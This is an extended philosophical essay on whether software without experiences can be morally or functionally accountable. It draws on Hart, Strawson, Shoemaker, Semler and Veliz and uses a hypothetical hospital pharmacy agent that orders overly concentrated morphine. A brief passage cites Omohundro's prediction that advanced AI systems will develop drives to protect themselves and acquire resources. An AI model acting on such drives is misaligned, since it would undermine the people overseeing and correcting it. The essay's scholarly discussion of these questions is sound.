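# Can Something Without a Mind Be Held Responsible? Functional and Moral Accountability

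## What does it mean to call something responsible?

Calling a person responsible for something usually means that others may ask that person to explain or repair it, or may blame them for it. People also use the word more loosely, without accusing anyone, as when they say that a frost was responsible for a poor harvest or that a treasurer is responsible for the accounts. Philosophers and lawyers have worked hard to distinguish these uses. Most of them assumed that where blame was at issue, the responsible party would be a human being or a group of human beings.

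Software now does work for which people used to hold one another responsible, and people increasingly talk about the software in the same terms. People disagree about whether this makes sense for a system that has no experiences and may not be a moral agent, meaning an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Whether any existing system has experiences is a separate question.

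Suppose a hospital pharmacy keeps its shelves stocked with a software agent bought from a vendor. The agent can order drugs from wholesalers without asking anyone, within a budget and a list of approved products. One night the usual strength of injectable morphine is out of stock, and the agent orders vials that are ten times as concentrated. According to its log, it chose them because they contained the same drug, were on the approved list and would arrive soonest. A pharmacist whose job includes checking deliveries shelves the boxes without reading the strength. A nurse draws up the usual volume, and the patient stops breathing and suffers lasting injury. People might say that the agent, the vendor or the pharmacist was responsible, and they might not all mean the same thing by the word.

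### Hart's sea captain

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility using a story about a shipwreck, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces in full. A captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship with all aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always held the winter storms responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths.

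Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought that outcome about, so a storm can be causally responsible as well as a captain. Being causally responsible does not imply being at fault. In Johnson's example, a driver has a heart attack and runs a stop sign. The failure to stop caused the crash, but the driver may deserve no blame for it. The pharmacy agent is causally responsible for the overdose, since without its order the strong vials would not have been on the shelf. So are the pharmacist and the vendor that designed how the agent chooses substitutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a real accident with many causes. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing,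 a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and one operator testified to having grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Even a complete list of causes does not identify who is to blame. When a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no one fittingly is, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

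Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position or an assigned task. The captain had it before the ship left port. The pharmacist is responsible in this sense for deliveries, and the vendor for anticipating what its product might do. The hospital has also assigned the agent a task, and staff will naturally describe the morphine order as a failure to do its job, but it is less clear whether an assigned task amounts to a duty. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on AI, role responsibility always brings moral responsibility with it, because anyone who neglects a duty is at least open to disapproval. That fits the chapter's examples of parents and teachers. If it holds for every role, then software that is not open to blame has no duties, and the hospital has merely set it a target. But if some duties can exist without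 the possibility of blame, a machine might have those.

Capacity responsibility, which the doctors found in the captain, is Hart's term for the abilities to understand what law or morality requires, to deliberate about those requirements and to act on the decision. As John Gardner notes in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008), Hart thought of these as psychological characteristics that a person can have in part, which is why lawyers speak of diminished responsibility. The pharmacist has these abilities. The agent compares products, checks them against a list and acts on the result, but it is hard to say whether that amounts to understanding a requirement. Hart's definition covers understanding, reasoning and control of conduct but not feeling, though he was writing about persons and may never have had reason to ask whether feeling is necessary.

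A party is liable if it must pay, make repairs or undergo a sanction. Someone who did nothing wrong can still be liable. Johnson explains that under strict liability, a company may owe damages for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. In Gardner's example, an insurer pays for a house damaged by a storm, and nobody did anything wrong. In the pharmacy case, the vendor or the hospital would be the obvious party to pay, depending on the law and the contract. The agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay. A legislature could perhaps change that by attaching a compensation fund to the agent, but it could not give the agent Hart's capacities by passing a law.

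Johnson explains blameworthiness in terms of these other senses. A person is typically to blame if they were able to understand and control their behaviour, did something wrong, such as neglecting a duty, and thereby caused harm. An example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and lets in a burglar. The pharmacist fits this description well. The agent caused harm and, at least loosely speaking, did what it was not supposed to do, so the case for blaming it depends on whether it was able to understand and control its behaviour.

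### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Hart treated moral responsibility as a single sense of the word, and later philosophers divided it. In the 1990s Gary Watson distinguished two kinds, which Neil Levy summarises in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses who she is and what she values. She is accountable for it when others can fairly sanction her for it. Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, shows how an act could be attributable to someone who isn't accountable for it. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to be another. He imprisons and tortures his subjects and is happy to be the sort of person who does so. His acts express his values as fully as anyone's do, but Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing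 had left him unable to see that the acts were wrong.

David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued for three kinds of moral responsibility by adding answerability, which is openness to demands for the reasons behind one's conduct. On his account, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgment about reasons, and accountability her regard for other people. In his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, he argued that someone may be responsible in one of these ways and not in another. He was writing about human beings, including psychopaths, but his division leaves open the possibility that software could be responsible in one way and not the others.

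In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker, Angela Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She regards what Shoemaker calls accountability as just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. One case they dispute is that of a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks that her caring reflects on her but that asking her to justify it would be pointless. Smith replies that the mother would have plenty to say, mostly about her history with her son, but Smith concedes that she sees no way to settle the disagreement by argument.

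The morphine order looks different under each heading. The agent favoured early delivery over a matching strength and would presumably do the same tomorrow, so the order reflects a settled tendency that belongs to the agent and not to anyone on the pharmacy staff. To object that this tendency is only a setting the vendor left behind, one would need some further difference between a setting and a value, because JoJo's values also came from someone else and his acts are still attributable to him.

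The log becomes important when we consider answerability. Smith says that she is not answerable for her height, because someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can only be asking for causes, not a justification. Gardner similarly distinguishes explaining oneself, by offering a justification or an excuse, from explaining oneself away, as when a man points out that the wind blew him sideways. The agent's entry (same drug, approved list, earliest delivery) reads like a bad justification, but it could equally be a record of which conditions a program checked. We can't tell which from the wording. Smith requires that the conduct reflect the person's evaluative judgments and that it be reasonable to expect her to defend them. The person need not have consciously reflected on her reasons at the time. So lacking experiences does not by itself exclude a system under Smith's test, but the system must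 make evaluative judgments.

In this report, "moral accountability" means accountability in Watson's and Shoemaker's sense, which is being a fitting target of blame or praise. This sense fits the agent least well. A pharmacist who skips the label out of laziness shows too little regard for patients, but it is hard to say what the agent's regard for patients would be, beyond the weight their safety has in its choices.

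### Resentment, and the alternative to it

Much of what philosophers now write about blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which starts from ordinary dealings between people. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will seriously resent him only if he acted out of contempt. Strawson called resentment a reactive attitude, along with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. These attitudes are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show, and they rest on a demand that others show us some regard.

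Strawson noticed that people deflect resentment with two kinds of plea. One is an excuse, such as that the person didn't know or that someone pushed him. An excuse shows that he did nothing wrong, because others can still demand that he show them regard, and he did. The other kind, which Watson later named an exemption, is that he is only a child or is deranged. If he is exempt, others can't demand this of him, either for a time or altogether.

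People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone exempt in this way. They see a person "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson thought one can negotiate with a person viewed wholly this way, but only pretend to reason or quarrel with him. The opposite is the participant attitude, which people take when they are involved with someone in a human relationship. The two attitudes are in tension but not strictly exclusive, and people sometimes view a normal adult objectively too, as an aid to policy, out of curiosity, or for relief from the strains of involvement.

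If the pharmacist explains that the wholesaler mislabeled the boxes, that is an excuse, and the patient's family may stop resenting the pharmacist while still seeing a responsible professional. For the agent, the objective attitude seems natural from the start. Engineers will want to know what went wrong and how to prevent it from happening again, and "managed", "handled" and "trained" describe their work almost literally. But Strawson was contrasting two ways of regarding human beings, and the people he exempts are exceptions within a practice that normally includes them. Software has never been part of that practice, so an argument for treating it objectively has to rest on what the software lacks, not just on its being unlike a normal adult.

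### Moral agency, consciousness and zombies

A common suggestion is that what it lacks is consciousness. The philosopher Jen Semler, in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), calls this the consciousness requirement and argues against it. She defines a moral agent as above, as an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions. Other philosophers have emphasized having moral duties, being open to praise and blame, or being competent in moral matters, and Semler points out that an entity can have at least some of these without the others. Moral agents contrast with moral patients, the entities that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. A baby and the injured person in the hospital bed are both moral patients, but the baby is not a moral agent.

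"Consciousness" is ambiguous as well. Ned Block, in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), distinguished phenomenal consciousness from another sense of the word that other writers had confused with it. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Sentience, as many writers use the term, is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Seeing a square, for example, is an experience, but it need not feel good or bad.

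By Block's definition, which Daniel Stoljar quotes in *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access conscious if its content is available for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Someone who knows that the morphine is out of stock can draw conclusions from it, act on it and mention it to a colleague. The pharmacy agent uses the same fact to compare products, place the order and write the log. If those operations count as reasoning and rational control, the agent already has some access consciousness, even if it experiences nothing. Semler thinks access consciousness is clearly necessary for moral agency, and she disagrees with defenders of the consciousness requirement only about whether phenomenal consciousness is necessary too.

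Philosophers isolate phenomenal consciousness by imagining a philosophical zombie, which is functionally identical to a human being but has no experiences. A zombie that touches a hot stove screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. It has the same information as its human double and acts on it in the same ways. The equivalent in ethics is a moral zombie, which behaves exactly like a moral agent but experiences nothing.

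The pharmacy agent is not a duplicate of any person, and it resembles a moral agent in only a few respects. An argument that it cannot be to blame may therefore depend on its narrow abilities and prove nothing about whether responsibility requires experience. To test that requirement, we have to suppose the system has every ability that can exist without experience, and then ask whether it still lacks anything that matters for responsibility.

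### Accountability without deserved blame

A less demanding approach is functional accountability, in which people assign a system duties, require it to account for what it does, and correct or sanction it, without claiming that it deserves blame. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made an influential proposal of this kind, separating the accountability of artificial agents from their responsibility.

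In *Between Hammer and Terminator* (2023), Giovanni Sileno and Tomasz Zurek ascribe responsibility to whoever determines that an act occurs, accountability to whoever justifies it, and liability to whoever takes the blame for it. These may be different parties. In a company, an employee may commit the misdeed, accountants keep the records that an investigation will need, and the company itself is liable in law. Sileno and Zurek also distinguish accountability before anything goes wrong, when auditors examine a process for compliance, from accountability after an incident, when investigators reconstruct a particular act.

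The hospital would first write down the pharmacy agent's duties, such as never changing a drug's strength without a pharmacist's approval. For every order, the agent would record which products it compared and which rule it applied, in a form that staff could check. Auditors would test it on past shortages before it went live. After the overdose, investigators would ask it for an account of the morphine order and compare that account with other evidence of what the program did, since a fluent explanation can be false. They could then narrow its authority, or retrain, suspend or replace it. Suspension would count as a sanction, even if nobody thought the agent deserved it, because the agent would lose authority on account of a failure.

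Most of this belongs to Strawson's objective attitude. The demand for an account fits less easily, because giving and asking for reasons is something participants do with one another, and Strawson held that anyone whose attitude is wholly objective can only pretend to do it. Functional accountability can avoid this pretence by requiring only that the account be accurate and that staff be able to use it to prevent the next error, without settling whether the agent means anything by it.

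Some philosophers would say that responsibility is little more than functional accountability. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where to apply a motive so that punishment and reward achieve their goal. Critics usually object that such theories leave out the attitude in blame, which is directed at a particular person for a past wrong. R. Jay Wallace made this objection to a later version by J. J. C. Smart. If Schlick was right, a system that responds to correction is close to being responsible in the only sense there is, whereas Wallace's objection implies that functional accountability serves some of the purposes of blame without being a form of it. Sileno and Zurek maintain that human beings remain ultimately responsible for what artificial systems do, and a hospital can hold a system functionally accountable on that understanding.

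### What "incoherent" can mean

People who object to holding machines responsible often call the idea incoherent, absurd or nonsensical. These words can express four different objections, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Contradiction is the most serious problem. "Married bachelor" is contradictory because being unmarried is part of what it means to be a bachelor. "Morally accountable thing without experiences" would be contradictory in the same way if having experiences were part of what moral accountability is. Gardner's argument about what he calls basic responsibility has this form. Basic responsibility is the ability to give justifications and excuses for what one does, and Gardner argues that no rule can confer it. A law that required officials to treat babies as responsible would create a legal fiction, and the babies would still be unable to explain themselves. This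 is a strong argument against calling anything responsible that cannot use reasons. To extend it to a system that can use reasons but feels nothing, a critic would first have to show that using reasons requires experience. Simply including experience in the definition of accountability does not show that.

A category mistake applies a term to the wrong kind of thing. Smith's remark about height illustrates this. A demand that she justify being short is not self-contradictory, but it has no true or false answer because nobody has reasons for their height. The matching charge against the hospital is that asking software "Why did you order that?" as a demand for justification makes the same mistake. Supporting this charge would require showing that the order did not depend on anything that deserves to be called judgment.

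Watson argued that praise and blame address a moral message to someone, and that they lose their "point" when that person lacks the moral understanding to take it in. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues instead that there is no point in designating something as responsible if the reactions of others cannot affect it, physically or mentally. Since present machines cannot be affected in that way, it concludes that holding them responsible would be "downright absurd". But a practice can make sense and still fail to achieve its purpose, so having no point does not make it absurd. Whether it has a point also depends on what people want from it. A hospital that suspends an artificial agent to protect the next patient achieves that aim whether or not the agent minds.

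An unfair practice is morally objectionable, but it can still be coherent. Wallace, Watson and Gideon Rosen all hold versions of the view that it is unfair to expose people to the sanctions involved in blame if they could not recognise or respond to the moral reasons they ignored. JoJo is the standard example. The same objection applies to software only if someone is treated unfairly. If the pharmacy agent is not a moral patient, it is not clear that anyone can treat it unfairly, and the objection will have to be made on behalf of somebody else. Perhaps that is the pharmacist, who is left with the vendor's share of the blame, or the injured patient, if the hospital suspends the program instead of giving the apology the patient was due.

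## Can a system that feels nothing act for moral reasons?

A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons. So to judge whether the pharmacy agent, or a far more capable successor, could be to blame for a harm, we need to know whether something that feels nothing can act for such reasons. In *Moral zombies* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that it can't. Semler thinks it can, and answers several of Véliz's arguments directly.

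Véliz imagines a moral zombie that gives to charity and stands up for vulnerable people, but can also betray, threaten and hit them. It isn't glad when it saves a life and feels no guilt when it takes one. She accepts that we can conceive of such a creature, but thinks we can't conceive of it as a moral agent. Being able to do good and harm isn't enough, since a hurricane does harm without being an agent of any kind. Her argument is roughly that acting for a moral reason requires valuing something, and valuing requires the ability to feel. The zombie therefore never acts for a moral reason, however well it behaves. She calls moral zombies "incoherent as moral agents", meaning that the idea contradicts itself, as the idea of a married bachelor does. For that charge to hold, feeling must be part of what valuing is, and not just something that accompanies it in human beings.

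Véliz uses "feeling" to mean sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Semler makes the broader claim that a moral agent doesn't need phenomenal consciousness of any kind. If Semler is right, Véliz is wrong, but someone could reject Véliz's argument and still think that a moral agent needs conscious experience, even if none of it feels good or bad.

Semler asks readers to imagine joining a team of engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot any sophisticated ability except consciousness. She goes through the abilities that moral agency seems to require and asks whether the team would get stuck on any of them. Other philosophers had already argued that people can be responsible for particular acts without being conscious of their reasons at the time. Semler's claim goes further, because the robot is never conscious of anything.

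### Beliefs, desires and intentions

On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, usually beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. The robot will therefore need such states. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. Believing this doesn't feel like anything, and she may rarely think about it, but she uses the belief when she packs her passport for Zurich. The leading theories define belief as an inner representation, a pattern in what someone does, or a state with certain causes and effects, and none of these definitions includes experience.

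Desire is harder, because wanting something often feels like something. Some philosophers hold that to desire a thing is partly to enjoy getting it or to look forward to getting it. Semler objects that if the pleasure comes from getting what we want, it is an effect of the desire and can't be the desire itself. That objection doesn't apply to the pleasure of looking forward to something, which comes before we get it. Her examples are more persuasive. Thea wants a marker so she can write on a whiteboard, and wants to write on it so she can share what she knows, but she may feel nothing in particular about either. Intentions seem to be largely a matter of having a plan. By these definitions, the pharmacy agent could believe that the usual morphine is out of stock, want the shelves full and intend to buy a substitute, provided that its internal states function as beliefs, desires and intentions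 do in a person.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser came to the opposite conclusion in 2015, in arguing against autonomous weapons. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, finds two arguments in their work. First, machines can only follow codes, and no code captures human moral judgment. Second, an autonomous weapon would not decide for the right reasons, because it would not decide for any reasons. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, they apply the second argument even to weapons whose moral decisions are as good as a human being's. On the accounts they draw on, treating something as a reason means either having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of an act, or being struck by a consideration as salient when thinking about acting. They deny that AI can do either. If Semler is right about belief, a machine can have the belief-like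 attitude. Being struck by a consideration sounds more like an experience, although it might only mean giving one fact extra attention and weight.

Some critics of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that it hardly matters whether a weapon has reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) imagines a soldier who acts for moral reasons but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon that has no reasons and does so 5 per cent of the time. It seems odd to insist on using the soldier. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues, similarly, that ordinary soldiers will probably act for the right reason but may not, whereas a machine without reasons can't act for the wrong one. Madock describes a war in which machines fight one another in a zone without civilians while every soldier stays at home, and argues that any theory that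 forbids even this is mistaken. These replies could all be correct even if machines never act for reasons, so they don't help Semler.

A more direct objection to her account of action is that all her examples involve conscious people. Kaitlyn can call her belief to mind whenever she likes, and perhaps it counts as a belief only because she can. But anyone who says this needs a theory in which belief requires the possibility of experience, and should explain why that requirement is needed, since existing theories seem to account for the passport example without it.

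### Knowing what "wrong" means

Toddlers act intentionally but aren't moral agents, and Semler thinks this is because they lack moral concepts. Roughly, she thinks someone has a concept if they can use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Similarly, someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Some AI systems already use moral words accurately, but she doesn't claim that this is enough.

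Experience seems irrelevant to the concept of democracy but much more relevant to the concept of pain. But as Semler points out, we also have a concept of pain that we apply to other people, whose pain we don't feel. A robot with only that concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and that pain changes how people behave. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

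Semler reports Raffaele Rodogno's argument that a robot without feelings would miss part of what "wrong" means. Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can tell which things are red and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw from this. But he thinks she can't grasp why people connect colours with moods such as calm or tiredness, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. He thinks people similarly grasp some aspects of morality only through moral emotions.

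Semler replies that it is too strict to deny the blind woman the concept of red because she misses a few inferences, and that she need not miss them. She can learn that blue calms people, read about the brain mechanisms behind this, and perhaps work out for herself that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Semler also cites Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a colour scientist who has learned every physical fact but has never left a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns something new when she first sees red, but according to Semler, they take it for granted that she already had the concept of red.

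Rodogno could agree that Mary has a concept of red but say that it lacks the most important part. For this to count against the robot, he would need to identify a moral inference that nobody could draw without emotions. The colour analogy doesn't supply one, since the blind woman can learn about blue and calm from other people. Semler's case also has a gap. She points out that a philosophical zombie would use the word "wrong" exactly as we do, but that is only because philosophers stipulate that it does everything we do. She allows that it may be an open empirical question whether anyone could design a system that uses the concept correctly without being conscious.

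### Reasons and instructions

Véliz discusses responding to reasons as part of autonomy. Nomy Arpaly lists eight things philosophers mean by "autonomy", and Véliz finds most of them useless for picking out moral agents. For example, one is the ability to get by without help, but tornadoes have that too. Véliz keeps only self-government and the ability to respond to reasons.

Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz says the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot doesn't want to relieve the person's aching arms and has no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz thinks a moral agent's reasons are things the agent cares about because it understands their moral significance.

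Sandis's *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* distinguishes facts that explain what someone does from considerations she acts on. If someone misses a lecture because she overslept, the oversleeping explains her absence, but she didn't treat it as a reason to stay away. If she keeps oversleeping and sees a doctor about it, the oversleeping is a consideration she acts on. In these terms, Véliz thinks that heavy groceries can explain what the robot does, but that the robot never acts on them as a consideration. Early delivery certainly explains the pharmacy agent's morphine order, but it is less clear whether the agent took early delivery to count in favour of the order.

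For Semler, the answer depends on what the agent can do. It has to notice morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against its options, and change its decision when they change. Noticing is not enough. Suppose Aleks will injure a bystander if he takes a quick route home. He might notice that this matters morally and still not count it against taking the route. And if he were dividing money between two people, he should be ready to divide it differently if he learned that one had stolen from the other. Semler thinks none of this requires feeling. People often learn that someone is in pain by hearing a scream, but they can also learn it from a written report. If a robot believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason, it has acted for a moral reason.

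Véliz also describes a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps off, but since it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. Yet two creatures that feel nothing could step off for different reasons. One might do so because it does whatever people ask. The other might also have stepped off without a request if it had seen her wince, and stayed where it was if moving meant crushing a child's hand. The second creature seems to be responding to her pain as a reason, while the first is following an instruction. We can draw this distinction without mentioning feelings, so Véliz's grocery robot may fail to have reasons only because it is crude.

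Véliz also writes that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason". Semler answers that people often reason their way to a decision when they feel no pull, or when they feel pulled equally in different directions. She adds that feelings can lead people astray, and mentions Ronald Arkin's claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't suffer from fear or frustration. Véliz could reply that a person who reasons coldly today is relying on things she came to care about when she was less cold. That reply would concede that an agent doesn't need to feel anything when it decides, and would instead require that it has felt something in the past.

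Véliz also thinks that no set of rules captures morality, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do. As Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs their argument, a machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment can be reduced to rules, and it can't be, so no machine can exercise it. A well-known source for the claim about rules is John McDowell, who thought that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Véliz gives the example of a programmer who doesn't want a machine to make people suffer, and so tells it not to make them cry. The machine will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but there will be other cases that nobody thought of.

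The weak step is the claim that a machine needs a moral code. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine can learn from sample cases instead. The programmer gives it a method for generalising from them and never has to write down a moral principle. Semler adds that if machines have trouble with judgments that no code captures, the cause is how people program them, not their lack of consciousness. Part of Véliz's worry remains, because sample verdicts are only stand-ins for morality and may be mistaken, although children also learn from other people's verdicts.

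### Understanding, and the evidence from psychopaths

Someone with a good moral rulebook could identify moral reasons and give each the weight the book assigns without understanding why they matter. Semler therefore adds moral understanding to her list and borrows a test for it from Alison Hills, which consists of six abilities. A trainee pharmacist who understands why the morphine order was wrong can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in her own words. If she learns that the vials were ten times as concentrated as the nurses expected, she can conclude that it was wrong to order them without a warning. If she hears only that the order was wrong, she can identify the concentration as the reason. She can also make both inferences in a similar case, such as one involving insulin for a child. Semler thinks none of these abilities requires experience, because they are all abilities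 to reason and to apply concepts to new situations.

Véliz discusses psychopaths when she considers the objection that algorithms fail to be moral agents only because they aren't clever enough. Psychopaths seem able to reason about morality but don't take it seriously. They have general intelligence, sometimes well above average, and can report what other people think is right, but they show no remorse or guilt. Véliz agrees with Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and aren't responsible for being the way they are.

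She sees that the example could also count against her, because psychopaths are sentient. She answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that without it there could be no guilt or compassion. She also cites research that links callousness in psychopaths to a high tolerance for pain, and suggests that they may be less sentient than other people.

Semler offers other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, in which case they are moral agents who act badly. Or they may fail to be moral agents because they have wide-ranging problems governing themselves rationally. She gives the same reply to Elisa Aaltola, who argues that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. According to Aaltola, psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but bad at sharing the feeling, while autistic people are the reverse. If psychopaths have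 other deficits as well, the comparison can't show which one undermines their moral agency.

Even if Véliz is right about psychopaths, they are a poor model for moral zombies. Psychopaths feel pain but give little weight to anyone else's, whereas a moral zombie that behaves like a decent person gives other people's pain a great deal of weight despite feeling none itself. The link between callousness and pain tolerance is evidence about how human beings come to care about one another, but there might be other ways to come to care. No one can check this directly because, as Semler admits, no known being can represent other people's feelings while having none of its own.

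Véliz thinks a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. She doesn't say that we must have felt a particular kind of pain to understand it. Someone who has never given birth can want to relieve the pain of childbirth. She describes sentience as the basis of an internal "moral lab". When we think about injuring someone, we imagine the result, perhaps flinch as we remember being hurt, and so have a motive to hold back.

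Semler argues that a little experience tells us less about what others feel than this suggests. Mel has been sad, but if she told someone with depression that she therefore understood what it was like, that person could fairly criticise her. A person who has never been a refugee can see why it matters morally that someone else is one. And we understand that it's wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Semler quotes Dror, who argues in discussing oppression that what matters is knowing that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, and not exactly what the hurt feels like.

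However, Mel knows what it is to feel bad, and so does everyone who worries about octopuses. Semler concedes that the people in her examples are conscious and that she hasn't shown anyone could understand morality without any experience at all. Véliz could say that when we pity the octopus, we are extending, however crudely, an idea of suffering that we got from our own case. Still, Semler can fairly ask what having felt some pain adds. Suppose the robot knows that pain is bad, that creatures try hard to escape it, and how badly a given injury will disrupt someone's life. Véliz's defenders need to explain why this isn't enough and why adding one toothache would make it enough. Their explanation should also cover wrongs that may not hurt anybody, such as breaking a promise to someone who has died. Véliz doesn't give one, relying instead on a conviction many people share that someone who had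 never felt anything bad wouldn't really know what was bad about hurting people.

### What moves an agent that has no feelings

Véliz describes her position as Humean. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without sentiments or passions. On this view, a system without feelings might know a great deal about right and wrong but have no motive to act on that knowledge. She quotes Shoemaker, who wrote that for someone with no emotional investment in what she might do, "all options are on an equal footing".

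Yet the pharmacy agent ranks its options, so it doesn't treat them all equally. Véliz would say that ranking isn't valuing, and that the "values" of a machine that feels nothing are at most items on a list with numbers attached. She also objects to the word "drives" in Steve Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI systems will develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. A human drive, such as hunger, works through feeling, so she thinks the word is misleading when applied to a program's intermediate goals.

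Hume's theory of motivation requires desires as well as beliefs, but this doesn't settle whether a system that feels nothing can act for moral reasons. According to Semler, the popular Humean account today defines a desire by its role in producing action, not by how it feels. Hume himself allowed for calm passions, which people know more from their effects than from any feeling, although he seems to have thought they involved a little feeling.

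Semler also argues from the failure of psychological egoism, which in its hedonistic form says that people always act to maximise their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject it and accept that people sometimes act for the sake of others, or because the act is right, regardless of how it will make them feel. Semler concludes that moral motivation doesn't require feelings, but the failure of egoism doesn't establish this. A man who helps a stranger out of compassion feels something, even if he is aiming at the stranger's good and not at his own pleasure. Véliz can reject egoism and still hold that he wouldn't have helped without the feeling. Semler's appeal to Kant answers this objection more directly, since Kantians think that reason can lead people to follow the moral law whatever they feel or desire, but it will persuade only people who think Kant was right.

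Véliz then suggests that an unfeeling agent could want other people to be well off, and might even have more desires of this kind than desires for itself, since it gets no pleasure from satisfying its own. But it might also have no such desires. She cites Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, as a warning that a very clever machine might not care about anyone's well-being. If the thesis is true, though, such a machine could also have other people's well-being as its final goal, and Véliz would then have to argue that having this goal still falls short of caring.

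### The burden of proof

Semler doesn't claim to have proved that moral agency is possible without consciousness, and she calls her claim about understanding somewhat speculative. She describes her main achievement as shifting the burden of proof to people who think consciousness is necessary. They must now explain why an unfeeling agent wouldn't properly have the abilities she discusses, or name a further ability that moral agency requires and that depends on experience. They can't return the burden to her just by pointing out that every uncontroversial moral agent is conscious. Every such agent also has a liver, so they would still need to explain why consciousness matters.

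Emotion-centred theories of responsibility, among which Semler counts Strawson's and Shoemaker's, tie being responsible to feelings such as resentment and guilt. She accepts that her argument won't convince people who hold these theories, and says they might even take it as a reason to prefer them.

Such a theory may not have to exclude the zombie, however. Strawson thought that we resent people for failing to show us good will. Véliz says that moral zombies can't act from good or ill will because they aren't sentient, but just before this she quotes Arpaly, who treats good will as responsiveness to moral reasons. By that definition, a zombie that responded to moral reasons would have good will. To exclude it, Véliz would have to say that responding to reasons involves feeling, which is what she set out to show.

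### Values that someone else chose

Another objection to the robot in Semler's story is that engineers decided what it would value. This objection applies whether or not the robot feels anything. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) argue that even if a robot had every capacity that moral agency requires, its history would deprive it of the autonomy needed for responsibility. They rely on Alfred Mele's account, in which an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it came to be the way it is, and they think that being engineered rules out such autonomy.

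Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares design to manipulation. Suppose X wants Z to suffer, and secretly arranges things so that Y can do only what will hurt Z. Y can still choose between damaging Z's reputation and emptying Z's bank account, and may be to blame if that is what Y really wants to do. Now suppose X instead tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of leaving Z alone. Courtenage concludes that Y is not responsible, because X planted the desire that Y acts on. Robert Kane called this covert nonconstraining control, in which the controller decides what the victim will want and then lets him do it.

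In Courtenage's view, designers do this to machines by settling what a machine will seek and how it will choose, to make sure it achieves the goal they want. This permanently excuses the machine, though not a company, whose human members have wills of their own. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because the designers would have chosen to add it. Nor would letting the machine rewrite its own code, because it would judge its design by standards that came from that design.

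Parents may shape a child much as designers shape a machine. They choose her first language and religion and influence her early ideas of fairness. When she grows up and questions these things, she uses a mind that her genes and upbringing formed. If a machine can't be responsible because it judges its design by standards that came from that design, it is hard to see how people can be responsible either.

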